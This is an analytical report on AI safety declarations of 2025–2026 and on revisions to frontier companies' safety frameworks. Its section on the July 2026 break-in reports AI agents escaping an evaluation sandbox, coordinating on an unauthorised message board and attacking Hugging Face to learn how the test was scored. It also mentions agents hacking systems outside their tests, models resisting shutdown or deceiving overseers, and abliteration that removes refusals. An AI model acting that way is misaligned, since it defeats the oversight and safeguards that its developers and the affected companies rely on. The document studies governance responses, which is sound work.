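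China had endorsed a warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so we cannot conclude that the organisers had to remove severe risk from the Paris statement to win China's signature. In Paris, Chinese experts called for cooperation on AI risks, and China announced a new body as its counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, told Bengio at a side event that his safety report was "very, very long" and that she had managed only the first 100 of 400 pages in Chinese. Hersey called this disparaging and saw it as a sign that China's position had changed. But a complaint about length is weak evidence of a change of policy, especially since Fu had signed the Beijing red lines a year earlier.

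India's influence on the text is hard to see. The 30 January draft names India as a co-chair but France's November note does not, so India may have taken on the role after France had settled most of the agenda. Singh had been involved for longer through the working group. In his speech, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for open-source systems and unbiased data, and answered worries about superhuman machines by saying that only humans hold the key to their shared future.

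India was also to host the next summit. After talking to senior figures, DGA Group expected India to put the word "safety" back into the title, but India called it the AI Impact Summit.

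## Three declarations of 2026: New Delhi, the Call for Control and the Paris Call

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 left out severe risk, as one earlier summit statement had. In July, AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. In September, leaders and ministers from twenty countries called for mandatory testing of frontier models and for work towards an international institution. In November, a smaller group of governments signed a third text with some of the companies concerned.

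### The New Delhi Declaration

The United States and the UK refused to sign the Paris statement of February 2025, but both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. China also endorsed it. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reprints the full text and gives the total number of endorsers as 88 countries and international organisations.

It does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "safe", "harm", "danger" or "frontier". The Paris statement had at least used "risks" and "safe".

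Governments came closest to the subject under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". They wrote that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects" remains important, and recognised the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, and technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They did not say what needed securing, so the passage could apply equally to stopping terrorists from designing a pathogen with a model and to protecting a bank's chatbot from hackers.

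Most of the declaration is about access to AI and its benefits. It has seven themes, which the Indian hosts called chakras, each with at least one initiative. The initiatives include a charter on sharing AI resources, a collection of use cases for other countries to copy, and a playbook for training workers. The Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices, could in principle include tests for dangerous capabilities, but the declaration contains no request for them. The International Network of AI for Science Institutions is meant to pool research capacity. Its name resembles that of the network of safety institutes launched at Seoul, which is absent from the declaration, as it was in Paris.

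Nearly all the verbs express the weakest levels of commitment. "We take note" and "we recognise" occur six times each. "Voluntary" occurs ten times, three of them in the phrase "voluntary and non-binding". A declaration creates no legal duty anyway, so the repetition probably served to reassure governments that the attached documents would not bind them either. *Commit* appears once, where governments "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations", a promise so vague that it is hard to see how a government could break it.

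The wording may also help to explain why the United States signed the New Delhi declaration. It did not sign in Paris, where the French hosts had kept terms it reportedly disliked ("inclusive", "sustainable", the United Nations and international governance). None of those terms is in the New Delhi text, not even "governance". Governments mention AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, and recommend energy-efficient systems. They also promise to respect "national sovereignty" while they work towards a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity.

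One would expect this if the Indian hosts had worded the declaration to avoid the American objections, but there is no direct evidence that they did. India may have lost little from the change, because it wanted affordable access to AI for poorer countries, and the declaration supports that at length without calling it inclusive.

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the US delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The US endorsement of the text was consistent with this position because the text set up only voluntary initiatives.

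Companies made separate pledges, which India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced as the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Foreign and Indian developers promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use their models, to inform policy on jobs and skills. They also promised to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. The second pledge has some relevance to safety because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language. But neither pledge includes a risk threshold or follows up on the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul.

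### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI, which had meant to keep the agents isolated, called the break-in a "warning shot". METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

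The incident changed what governments could say about loss of control. At Bletchley and Seoul they had described it only as a possibility, and the organisers in Paris had treated it as science fiction. By September, leaders had signed the Call for Control. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland states that AI systems have already got round testing safeguards.

The leaders' description closely fits the July attack, but the link is an inference because they did not name OpenAI or Hugging Face. They may have had more than one event in mind, since Reuters later reported that Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

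Most AI safety proposals since 2023 had focused on testing models before release, but the agents in this break-in did their damage during a test. A pre-release testing rule would not have prevented the break-in unless the rule also covered how securely companies run their tests.

### The Call for Control

Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. There are more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and one of the 22 is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc,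 2026) reported 21 countries. The text was open to new endorsements, so another country may have joined overnight.

The call's signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, while Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed. Most of the companies the call concerns are therefore based in countries that did not support it. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency. He may have preferred to keep his options open, though he has not said so on record.

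The text is less than 300 words long and makes three requests. The first is for companies to develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Qualified evaluators should have "sufficient access to assess risks". None of the government texts from the four summits had called for mandatory testing. The Seoul commitments left it to companies to consider outside evaluation "as appropriate", a qualifier this text omits. The request for access restores part of the UK government's 2023 guidance for companies, but in less detail, so a company and an evaluator could still disagree about how much access is sufficient.

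The leaders addressed their request for "mandatory" testing to companies, and a company can make testing mandatory only under its own rules, which it can later rewrite. Stanciuc read the word in its ordinary sense, as a call for compulsory testing. That would require a law, and the leaders did not promise to pass one or ask other governments to. A developer that wrote "we always test before release" into its safety framework could claim to have met that part of the request.

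The second request is that governments and regional organisations develop common standards further and strengthen transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". At Seoul, leaders had listed incident monitoring only as a step that their cooperation "may include". Governments should also make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This gave governments without a large AI developer a practical reason to sign, much as the passages on development had at Bletchley.

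The third and most ambitious request is for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". For example, if states had agreed on how much help a model could give somebody making a pathogen before it counted as too much, the institution would call a meeting when a new model exceeded that level. It could not stop the developer, but governments would at least have to discuss the model at a time that the developer did not choose.

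The Call for Control includes thresholds, which the Paris and New Delhi texts lacked. Unlike the thresholds ministers planned at Seoul, these trigger a meeting of states, so states don't have to agree in advance on which safeguards are adequate. Somebody still has to choose the threshold and measure whether a model has crossed it. The leaders did not say who would do either, and "explore" commits nobody to creating the institution.

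The leaders also wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", which is firmer than the "should be" of the Bletchley Declaration. But the Call for Control doesn't use *commit* or *will* for the signatories' own actions. On the ladder of verbs, "call for" is close to *encourage*. It has some weight in the second and third requests, where the signatories belong to the groups they are addressing, but very little in the first, because no company had signed.

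### Who signed the Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people joined by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States did not sign the Paris Call, nor did China, Google or Meta.

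The lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada named six governments on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The latest official list, published a day later in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, for a total of nine. It omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, without explanation, which reduces the number of companies from ten to nine. It also omits the four civil society groups on the Canadian list, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero.

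Fifteen of the twenty countries behind the Call for Control, including Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore, did not sign the Paris Call. Neither did the European Commission. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both. France, Japan and the UK, which Stanciuc had listed in September as absent from the Call for Control, signed the Paris Call in November.

The UK signed the Paris Call, which covers cyberattacks and weapons, although the United States did not. This fits the UK's official reason for refusing the 2025 Paris statement, national security, better than the idea that it was following Washington. But the UK had a different prime minister by the time it signed the Call, so the signature is weak evidence of the previous prime minister's motives.

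Five of the sixteen companies that made the original Seoul commitments signed the Paris Call: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some other signatories build specialised products, such as Synthesia, which makes AI-generated video, and Black Forest Labs, which is known for image models. The Call's demanding passages apply to "developers of frontier models", so it is unclear how much these companies have promised. Hugging Face also signed, four months after OpenAI's agents attacked it.

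### The three commitments

The Paris Call says that earlier efforts prepared the ground for it, and names the Seoul commitments, the Call for Control and the Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries started in 2023 in order to agree on conduct for AI developers. It does not mention the New Delhi Declaration or the statement from the 2025 Paris summit, which Macron also hosted.

The signatories first committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to focus on "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and on risks from autonomous or misaligned models, "including loss of control". It covers the two harms that ministers named at Seoul and adds cyberattacks, which they had left out. The signatories also recognised the role of the network of safety institutes,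 under its new name, after two summits in a row had not done so.

They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If companies do this, outsiders could compare models much more easily than they can from separate company reports. But the text does not specify who decides which findings are sensitive. A finding that a model can help with a biological weapon probably is, so the most important results may stay private.

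The second commitment, on responsibility, contains both the firmest and the most heavily hedged language in the Paris Call. The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, throughout a model's life, under official oversight and with independent evaluation by third parties. This wording is unhedged, but its force depends entirely on national standards, and there is nothing to comply with where the authorities have none.

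Frontier developers then commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The word "appropriate" occurs only twice in the declaration, both times in this sentence. The repetition suggests that somebody inserted a second hedge without deleting the first, which is a common sign of hurried negotiation, but no draft is public to confirm this. The phrase "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" may matter most, because a company that already lets a government institute test some of its models can argue that it need not do more.

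Developers also commit to build "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down the models they control, including those still in training or used only by their own staff. None of the earlier government texts or the Seoul commitments contains this promise. It covers agents like those in the July break-in, which were running inside OpenAI and not in a released product. Limiting the promise to models that developers control is sensible, because they can't switch off a model that other people have downloaded.

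The Paris Call's weakness is that it requires an off switch without stating when developers would use it. The Ditchley scientists had tied a shutdown to red lines, and the Seoul commitments had tied a halt to each company's own thresholds. The Paris Call also lists "restrictions" and "pauses" as examples of the required mechanism, so a company might comply with something short of a full shutdown.

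The developers used weaker verbs on other matters. They "acknowledge" the risk from people who remove a model's safeguards, including by abliteration, which alters an openly available model so that it stops refusing requests. They "recognize the importance" of monitoring new capabilities in real time and of protecting researchers who report problems internally. They are "committed to working on" a governance structure with independent oversight. Even a promise to work on independent oversight is an advance on Seoul, where companies promised only internal arrangements.

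Bengio and his co-authors had asked for legal liability before Bletchley, but governments left it out there. In the Paris Call, governments raised it but only recognised the need for laws to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders. The stated reasons for this clarity are to protect the people affected and to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development".

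The third commitment is to share information and build early warning systems. The heading uses "committed", but the text below it says only that the signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones. They want this to include "precursor signals", meaning signs of trouble before any serious harm. A company that reported a near miss would give others time to look for the same fault. But the signatories set no reporting deadline and named no one to receive the reports.

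At the end, governments make one firm promise. Policy makers "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" for whistleblowers, including company employees, to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Governments had avoided the verb *commit* on safety at both Bletchley and Seoul. This promise shows that they will use it when the action is modest and within their own power.

### From mandatory testing to testing where appropriate

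Comparing the autumn texts shows how much changed in seven weeks.

| Subject | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | "Mandatory" | No separate requirement |
| Outside evaluators | "Sufficient access to assess risks" | Developers support them "where appropriate" |
| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting |
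| International body | Explore an institution to set standards and enable verification | Explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents |
| Capability thresholds | Crossing one brings states together | None |
| Shutdown | None | Developers commit to fail-safe mechanisms |
| Whistleblowers | None | Governments commit to confidential channels |
| Liability | None | Governments "recognize the need" for clear laws |

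The language on testing did soften, losing the words "mandatory" and "pre-deployment" and the request for access. The "strict compliance" clause partly substitutes for them, since a country that required testing before release could rely on it. But the clause leaves each country to decide whether to require testing, whereas the leaders in September had made the same request of every company.

The text may have weakened because companies now took part in the negotiations, or because the group of governments had changed. The hedges qualify the promise that would let outsiders examine the companies' models, and "existing practices and arrangements" is language a company might well ask for, which suggests company influence but doesn't prove it. Among the governments, neither the French hosts nor the UK and Japan had endorsed mandatory testing in September. Thresholds and the proposed institution,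 which were tasks for states, also disappeared. The companies may have opposed them too, but governments that had not signed the Call for Control are at least as likely a cause.

The comparison also makes September's Call for Control look stronger than it was. Leaders could easily demand mandatory testing from companies that had not agreed to anything and did not have to reply. In November's Paris Call, the developers themselves made public promises under their own names. OpenAI will have broken one of those promises if it fails to build a shutdown mechanism, whereas it could ignore the Call for Control without breaking its word. The demand for testing became weaker between September and November, but the later text has the developers' agreement.

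One small difference between the published versions strengthens the text. The Canadian version says that results are urgent in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add "verification". The Canadian page seems to have gone online about an hour before the French one, so somebody may have added the word at the last moment. In September, leaders had wanted an international institution whose functions included verification. The November text mentions verification only once and makes nobody responsible for it.

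### Whether the Paris Call has teeth

The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc, who also noted that it has no shared risk limits. The answers to the six questions support this criticism.

| Question | New Delhi | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | None | AI systems breaking out of tests and into real systems | Cyber and CBRN misuse; loss of control |
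| Actor | Signatories, only for "shared understanding" | Companies that had not signed; governments; UN members | Policy makers and developers, partly with separate duties |
| Verb | "Take note" and "recognise" | "Call for" | "Commit", alongside "recognize" |
| Threshold | None | To trigger a meeting, but undefined | None |
| Date | None | None | None |
| Check and consequence | None | Evaluators and possible verification, but no consequence | National oversight and hedged evaluation, but no stated consequence |

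The Paris Call does best on the first three questions and poorly on the rest. It sets no date, so nobody can say that a developer is late with its shutdown mechanism. The deadline in the Seoul commitments carried no penalty, but it let outsiders name the companies that missed it.

There is no record of a direct reply from the organisers to CeSIA. Macron had argued for the agreement on the day of the signing, in a post that Stanciuc reproduced. He wrote in French that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on three priorities: evaluating the risks of the most advanced models better, independently and publicly; sharing alerts about serious incidents; and making developers more responsible. Like the British press releases after Bletchley and Seoul, his post describes firmer commitments than the text contains. Bessent took part for the United States, which did not sign, and under the text,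 evaluation is independent only where appropriate and public only where the findings are not sensitive.

A better defence of the Paris Call than Macron's is that it says far more about severe risk than the two summit declarations before it, and that its promise on shutdowns is specific enough for an outsider with access to the company to check. National regulators could also attach consequences to the "strict compliance" clause by adopting demanding standards. But those consequences would come from national law, and the Paris Call would have contributed only the companies' prior agreement not to resist that law.

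On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His appeal resembles the third request in the Call for Control, but adds a deadline, which both autumn texts lacked. However, Guterres cannot commit UN members to anything, and the United States had rejected a global framework in New Delhi.

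## What happened to the companies' own safety frameworks

Governments wrote less about severe risk at Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, then returned to it in the autumn of 2026. Changes to companies' safety frameworks matched this timing poorly, which suggests that companies were not taking their cue from governments. OpenAI did relax a limit on releases two months after the Paris summit, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause a few days after the New Delhi Declaration. But Google added to its framework after both summits, and OpenAI announced much tighter controls on its own research a month before the Call for Control.

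### Three years of revisions

The dates below come mainly from the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's list of its framework's editions and, for OpenAI's first framework, AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

| Date | Edition | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First framework, with an implied pause if safeguards fall behind |
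| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI beta | Limits on release and development by level of risk |
| 17 May 2024 | Google 1.0 | First framework |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | New threshold for AI research; less frequent testing |
| 4 February 2025 | Google 2.0 | Covers models that deceive their overseers |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | High-risk models releasable with safeguards; clause on rivals |
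| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Less protection required against insiders |
| 22 September 2025 | Google 3.0 | Adds harmful manipulation and resistance to shutdown |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Drops the pause; adds regular risk reports |
| 17 April 2026 | Google 3.1 | Adds lower thresholds and stronger security |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | More outside review; revised thresholds |
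| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI, separate framework | Matches its practices to new laws |

The April edition of Google's safety framework was still its newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first framework grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, needed a higher level than an ordinary chatbot. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models improve faster than its safeguards.

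The promise had an exception from the start. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund trace it to a footnote. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. From October 2024 it could also do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic would also make the case for regulation to the US government.

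In the October 2024 edition, Anthropic also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well. It replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold, and added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development.

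One change by Anthropic went against what governments had just written. At Seoul in May, ministers had named autonomous replication as an example of severe risk. Five months later, Anthropic decided that a model capable of such replication, at the level the company originally had in mind, would lead to more testing and faster preparation but would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards.

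Anthropic also published a review of its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal and responded to the late tests partly by giving itself more time. Few developers have published such a list of lapses, but Anthropic was assessing its own compliance.

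The 2025 revisions were smaller. In March, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its third level of security had to stop, and put that level into force for the first time. Anthropic argued that weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that stolen weights were less likely to cause this. The reasoning is plausible, but the company narrowed the requirement just as it had to meet it.

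### What replaced the pause in 2026

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 edition has no such commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

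The difference between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry is large for the most dangerous models. For a model that could replace the few experts able to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as its present ones, extend them to more uses of the model and share advice with policymakers. It recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that even a well-funded group could not misuse such a model or steal its weights. That would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. This level is meant to stop theft by states.

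Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, it will wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research has begun to speed itself up dramatically. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

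Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds were ambiguous. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that risk was low, but slower laboratory trials had not shown that it was high. Second, politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth, with little federal action on safety. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, since RAND described its fifth security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic added in the policy that if only the careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

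In return, the company took on more publication duties. Every three to six months it must issue a Risk Report on its public models and the riskiest of those it uses internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must acknowledge a significant risk even if competitors' models make its own contribution small. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls non-binding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards.

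Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. In April 2026, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, demand a review in other cases and approve the reviewers. The July edition requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions, but it also reduced internal access to the fully unredacted report, which must now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

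The list of risks also changed. It now included sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems, but no longer included radiological and nuclear weapons or references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals. The break-in at Hugging Face five months later made the removal of the cyber references look poorly timed.

### Was dropping the pause a retreat?

Williams and Freund were "rather negative" at first and became more favourable as they studied the text. They feared that Anthropic would be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because publishing a worrying report would hurt it less than breaking a public promise to pause. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise and skip the extra transparency. But they pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. They had doubted that it would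 ever pause, and thought the old rule gave it a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a harsher conclusion from similar premises. He thought Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. He still preferred that Anthropic change its commitments openly rather than break them silently later.

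The old exception weakens the charge that Anthropic gave up an absolute promise, but the default did change. Before 2026, Anthropic could go ahead without the promised safeguards only if it had a reason connected with its rivals, whereas now it has to stop only if it has evidence about them. A company racing others under uncertainty will make different decisions under these two rules, even if its managers are equally cautious.

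By November 2026, Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Anthropic therefore slowed down after removing its promise to do so, but because the decision was voluntary, the company can reverse it at any time.

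### OpenAI's release limit and its clause on rivals

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The April 2025 edition allowed it to release a "high" risk model once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The two rules overlap, since a developer that reduces a high risk far enough could call the result medium. But the new rule depends more on whether the safeguards are good enough, which OpenAI itself decides.

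OpenAI also wrote that it might "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, as reported in *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). To make such a change, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune interpreted the policy as allowing OpenAI to release even a "critical" risk model if a rival already had a similar one on the market.

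OpenAI removed manipulation from the framework at the same time. It said it would deal with the danger through its terms of service, by restricting political campaigning and lobbying and by watching for violations. But the company now gave prominent attention to misaligned models used inside OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, called this much better than the single sentence on alignment in the previous edition. The review also said that OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company covered only dangers it had already named and could measure.

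In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices matched new requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's risk tiers cover cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI had dropped manipulation when the choice was its own, so the topic's return in a document written for regulators suggests that the law prompted the change.

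OpenAI's biggest change in conduct came outside any new edition of its safety framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

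Before the break-in, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered most dangerous. After it, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools by models at least as capable as Sol, which it had recently released. For Astra, the requirement covered every use with tools. OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. It estimated that the monitoring would take roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, and promised to add these safeguards to its framework. Using that much computing power suggests a serious commitment, but OpenAI introduced the requirement after an attack that its previous system had failed to prevent.

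### Google's additions

Google revised its framework three times without retreating as visibly as its two competitors. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented the September 2025 edition as covering more risks. The edition added harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its own framework five months earlier, and gave more attention to models that might resist being shut down, according to AiNews' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework With New AI Risk Domains*.

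Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a second set of thresholds for "significant" harm, below the existing ones for "severe" harm. A model reaches one of the new thresholds if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control. Google also raised the security it recommends for models that cross its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, to a standard meant to resist insiders and well-resourced criminals. Anthropic had lowered its security standard for insiders the year before, so competition had not pushed every company in the same direction.

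Google's rules on stopping are weaker. It will not release a model until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, but it requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, not for internal use or further development. Security measures do apply during development, but Google can accept less than the recommended level if that level matches what others provide for similar models. At Seoul, Google promised not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, but its framework covers deployment much more fully than development.

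In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team welcomed the framework's lower thresholds and better security but found little outside accountability. Google involves external parties where it considers this appropriate, and does not specify who can block a release or what happens if its own teams disagree.

Google has sometimes gone further than its framework requires. In September 2026, it gave only restricted access to its most powerful model instead of releasing it to the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The framework did not clearly oblige Google to commission any of this testing.

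Meta and xAI both published their first frameworks in February 2025, around the deadline set at Seoul. Meta promised to stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophic cyberattack or weapons attack if it could not reduce the risk. xAI issued only a draft, missed its own deadline for finishing it, and published a full version that August. The full version included numerical limits, which are rare in these documents, but one of them was lax, allowing xAI to release a model that lied in fewer than half the cases on an honesty test.

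### The same exception in three frameworks

All three leading companies make some of their safeguards depend on what their competitors do.

| Framework | Condition | Effect | Check on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival is about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | It argues for regulation to the US government |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | It announces the change |
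| Anthropic, February 2026 | Other developers' models already pose the risk | Anthropic may use this to justify going ahead | Board and trust approve; Risk Report explains |
| Google, April 2026 | A public model is as capable and less well protected | Google may count its own added risk as low | Internal review |

Each exception makes sense on its own. If anyone can already download a model that gives instructions for making a nerve agent, withholding a second such model prevents little harm. But when several companies reason this way, each weak release lowers what the next company has to do, because companies measure themselves against what is already on the market. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than its competitor slows this process but does not prevent it.

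Companies therefore narrowed the Seoul promise, which has no such exception, when they wrote their own policies.

### What the grades can tell us

No study has graded the same frameworks before and after each summit, so the available scores are better evidence of the frameworks' quality than of whether they weakened.

Stelling and colleagues produced the most detailed assessment, using criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, closing less than half of its gap to a full score. The most common omissions included numerical limits on acceptable risk and a stated capability at which a company would pause development. The scores date from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its framework and Google published its latest edition. They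 also cover only what companies had written, and what companies do may be better or worse.

The Midas Project's stricter verdict dates from February 2025, so it cannot show a change either. METR's count of companies with published frameworks could, but it was still twelve, including Anthropic, when Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026. The weaker Paris and New Delhi declarations did not lead companies to withdraw their frameworks, and no visible wave of new ones followed.

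### Alleged breaches

The best-known accusation under the Seoul commitments concerns Google. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, about the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had released the model in March without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests, and published a short one about three weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its promises. The complaint fits the spirit of the Seoul text, which commits companies to transparency, but the text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so the late model card did not clearly break the commitments.

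In July 2026, outside experts thought the break-in at Hugging Face might show that an OpenAI model was above the "critical" threshold, at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI did not confirm this. It said the more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype that it had never meant to release and had since deactivated.

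Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that Astra, a separate model, "may meet" the critical threshold. Many of Astra's training and testing tasks remained paused, while others continued under the new security rules. That may well satisfy the pledge if the new controls are good enough, but outsiders could not tell from the announcement whether they were, or whether Astra had crossed the threshold.

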